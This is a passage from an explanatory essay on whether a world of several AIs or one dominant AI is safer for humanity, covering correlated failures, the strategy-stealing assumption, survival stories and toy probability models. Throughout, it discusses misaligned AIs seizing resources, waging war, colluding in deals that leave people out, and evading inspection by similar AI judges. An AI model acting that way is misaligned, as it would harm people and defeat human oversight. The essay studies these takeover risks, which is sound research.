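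Shared causes also have an advantage, because they make it possible for every AI to be aligned. In both cases, humanity has on average one ally among the ten AIs, but its chance of having enough allies depends on how many it needs.

| Allies needed among ten AIs | Chance if the AIs are independent | Chance if they all turn out alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 10% |
| 3 | 7% | 10% |
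| 6 | about 0.01% | 10% |

People are better off with AIs that are as different from one another as possible if one AI ally is enough for humanity to survive, but with AIs that all turn out alike if it needs three or more.

Developers may also find it hard to make AIs that fail differently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that choosing models whose answers differ in meaning does not reduce shared failures if they still generate those answers in similar ways.

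### Whether one ally could hold its own

One allied AI among ten might be enough for humanity to survive if it could keep its share of power. Paul Christiano argues for this in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He imagines that misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. If people divide into 99 groups, each as capable as the misaligned AI, the contest is symmetrical, so no group should gain less influence than the AI does. Humanity as a whole would therefore keep about 99%.

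The strategy-stealing assumption is that whatever strategy a misaligned AI can use to gain long-run influence, a similar-sized group of people with aligned AI can use a similar one. The name comes from a proof that the second player cannot have a winning strategy in games where an extra move never hurts, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. If the assumption holds, and nine of ten AIs are misaligned while the tenth is allied with humans and has a tenth of the world's resources, that ally should keep about a tenth of the influence.

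But an ally has to protect people who need air, food and a narrow range of temperatures, while its rivals need to protect only machines. Even a small handicap compounds. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources, and protecting people makes each doubling of the ally's resources take 10% longer. The ally has about 53% as much as its rival after the rival's tenth doubling, and about 4% as much after the fiftieth. The ally could reduce the handicap by moving people into shelters early, or it could stop the contest before the gap grew too large.

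The symmetry also fails if destroying is easier than defending. An ally can copy a rival's plan for building factories, but it can't protect people by copying a plan to kill everyone with a virus. If each of nine misaligned AIs had an independent 1% chance each year of releasing such a weapon, the chance that at least one did so within ten years would be about 60%. With only one such AI, it would be just under 10%. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, which favours a world of many AIs, also lists the unchecked spread of dangerous technology among its risks.

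People might also weaken the AIs on their own side. Wei Dai argued in a comment on Christiano's post that an AI that defers to its users' mistakes will do worse than one that pursues its goals without such limits, especially if hostile AIs can exploit those mistakes. People also could not copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. An allied AI that waited an hour for human approval of each decision would lose a cyberwar that lasted minutes. After one AI rebelled, people might even switch off all the others and lose the only systems able to fight it.

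Christiano replied that the users would not have to choose the strategy. They could ask their AI to gain resources and keep the users in control, and leave the details to it. That would remove most of the delay, but the users would have to trust an AI whose actions they could not check. Christiano also worried that people might hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

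A single AI ally is therefore most useful to humanity in a slow contest over resources, where it needs to keep only a small share of them. It is much less useful in a fast war, or in a world where any one AI can kill everyone.

### Deals that leave people out

AIs could also avoid war by making a deal at humanity's expense. For example, nine misaligned AIs might agree to divide the Earth's land and energy among themselves. Such a deal could be stable and fair to each AI but still wipe out humanity.

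An AI allied with humanity could prevent this with a fairly small sacrifice. Suppose ten equally strong AIs are dividing resources worth 100, and leaving people alone would reduce the other nine AIs' gains by 2 in total. The ally could give the others 3 of its share of 10 in exchange for a promise to leave people alone, and every AI would be better off. But the ally would have to remain strong enough to enforce the promise, because the others would gain by breaking it later.

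Inspection might not reveal a conspiracy among similar AIs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reports that a model used as a judge favours models similar to itself, so even an honest AI inspector might miss warning signs in an AI built the same way. Similarity might also help AIs trust one another, which would make war less likely but collusion easier.

People might be able to bargain for themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare them to small states, which can influence world politics by joining coalitions. Whether this works depends on how evenly power is divided. If two AIs each hold 45% of the power that matters and people hold 10%, either AI can gain a majority by allying with them. If one AI holds 60%, it doesn't need them. People would be most valuable as allies early on, while they still own the chips and run the power stations. Even then, the winner could still turn on them after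 the war.

Thompson (2025) is more hopeful, arguing in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that even AIs that want only wealth would treat people less harshly if people could flee to a rival, much as governments may keep taxes low if taxpayers can easily leave. A single AI that had trapped everyone would still have some reason not to ruin them, because it could keep taking part of what they produced. But people would be worse off than under competing AIs, which supports the view that several AIs are safer. Like any trade with an AI, this protection lasts only while machines can't do people's work more cheaply, and a war could close the borders people would need to cross.

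### Survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues list four "survival stories", each of which describes a way for humanity to avoid destruction by AI over the next few thousand years:

- In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research.
- In alignment, powerful AIs have no goal that leads them to destroy us.
- In oversight, people can reliably detect and disable any AI that does have such a goal.

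They treat the four stories as layers of protection, any one of which is enough for humanity to survive. They estimate the risk of destruction by multiplying together each layer's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. The risk is about 6% (0.5 to the fourth power) if each layer has a 50% chance of working, and about 66% if each has a 10% chance.

A war between superintelligent AIs could happen only after both plateaus had failed. With only the last two layers left, the risks under the same assumptions are 25% and 81%.

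Alignment in this sense requires very little. An AI interested only in abstract mathematics or in exploring space might leave us alone. But its indifference would protect people much less in a war, because the fighting could kill them as a side effect. Cappelen and colleagues add that indifferent AIs would not satisfy developers, who would keep building more useful and possibly more dangerous ones. In some of their other stories, AIs rule the Earth but leave people a kind of wildlife refuge, or people escape to Mars or to distant planets. Distance might help people avoid the fighting, but a Martian colony that still needed supplies from Earth would not survive a long war on Earth.

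The list barely covers the possibility that misaligned AIs keep one another in check. Dung (2025) argues in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* that this could save us without alignment or oversight. No single human has ever destroyed humanity, partly because nobody is powerful enough to do it alone and large groups struggle to agree on such a goal. If there were many similarly powerful AIs and they rarely coordinated, humanity might survive them for the same reasons.

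Cappelen and colleagues accepted this as a fifth story. If it had a 50% chance of working when alignment and oversight had both failed, it would cut the 25% risk to 12.5%. Dung concludes that their method gives only an upper limit on the risk, because it may leave out other ways to survive. Arguments that add up the ways humanity could be destroyed give only a lower limit, since they may also be incomplete. Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle but doubt that they have missed much.

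The human comparison works only if no AI can kill everyone by itself, and even then the standoff between AIs would have to last. In the original paper, Cappelen and colleagues warn that safety and danger will not grow at the same pace, so a new ability could upset the standoff before the other AIs could counter it. If the standoff had a 0.1% chance of ending in disaster each year, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving for a thousand years.

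### An illustration with numbers

A simple calculation can combine these conditions. The numbers are made up to show how the answer changes, and are not estimates.

With one dominant AI, let a be the chance that it is aligned and k the chance that a misaligned one spares humanity. The chance of survival is

a + (1 − a)k.

With several AIs, let w be the chance of war, p the chance that humanity survives if there is no war, d the chance that it lives through a war, and v the chance that it is then left alive. The chance of survival is

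(1 − w)p + wdv.

| Case | Inputs | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant AI | a = 0.1, k = 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Several AIs, moderate risk of war | w = 0.5, p = 0.6, d = 0.7, v = 0.4 | 0.44 |
| Several AIs, frequent and deadly war | w = 0.9, p = 0.6, d = 0.3, v = 0.4 | 0.17 |

Having several AIs is safer than having one dominant AI in the second row and more dangerous in the third. Raising the chance of war alone would not reverse the second row's ranking, because with its values of d and v, even a certain war would leave humanity with a 0.28 chance of survival, the same as with one dominant AI. If war is as deadly as in the third row, one dominant AI is safer when the chance of war exceeds two-thirds.

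If we start from the second row and change one input at a time, a single AI becomes the safer option when p falls below 0.28, k rises above 0.38, or a rises above 0.3. The last two results are misleading because the inputs are connected. If there were several AIs, better alignment would also give people more allies among them, and whatever led a dominant AI to spare people would probably lead the winner of a war to spare them too.

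Shared flaws affect the result mainly through p. Suppose ten AIs stay at peace, and humanity has a 90% chance of surviving if at least one of them is an ally and a 20% chance if none is. Then p is about 0.66 if the AIs turn out independently of one another, but 0.27 if they all turn out alike, which lowers the second row's total from about 0.47 to just under 0.28. A common flaw in training could cancel the whole advantage of having several AIs, even if it didn't make them more likely to fight.

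The value of v also needs a justification. It would be 0.4 if an aligned AI had a 25% chance of winning the war and any other winner had a 20% chance of sparing people. But if the war left one winner that was no more likely to be aligned than a lone dominant AI, v would be 0.28. War could then only hurt people's chances, because they would face the same odds as with one AI from the start and would have to survive the fighting first. In that case, several AIs would be safer than one only if they often kept the peace and treated people well. With the second row's values of w and d, p would have to be above 0.36, and with the third row's, no value of p would be high enough.

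Nobody can measure these inputs yet. Estimates of k range from almost zero, for MIRI, to about 0.75, if survival means only avoiding extinction and Greenblatt's figures are right. Bargaining theory can explain what could make w high or low, but neither it nor games between language models can give a number for it. The value of d is the chance that humanity survives the war, not the share of people who do. If a war that killed most people but left scattered communities counted as survival, d might be 0.95 instead of 0.3, and the third row's result would rise from 0.17 to 0.40. Two people who agree about how the war would go could therefore still disagree about whether several AIs are safer than one, if one counts only extinction as a failure and the other also counts a collapse that lasts for thousands of years.
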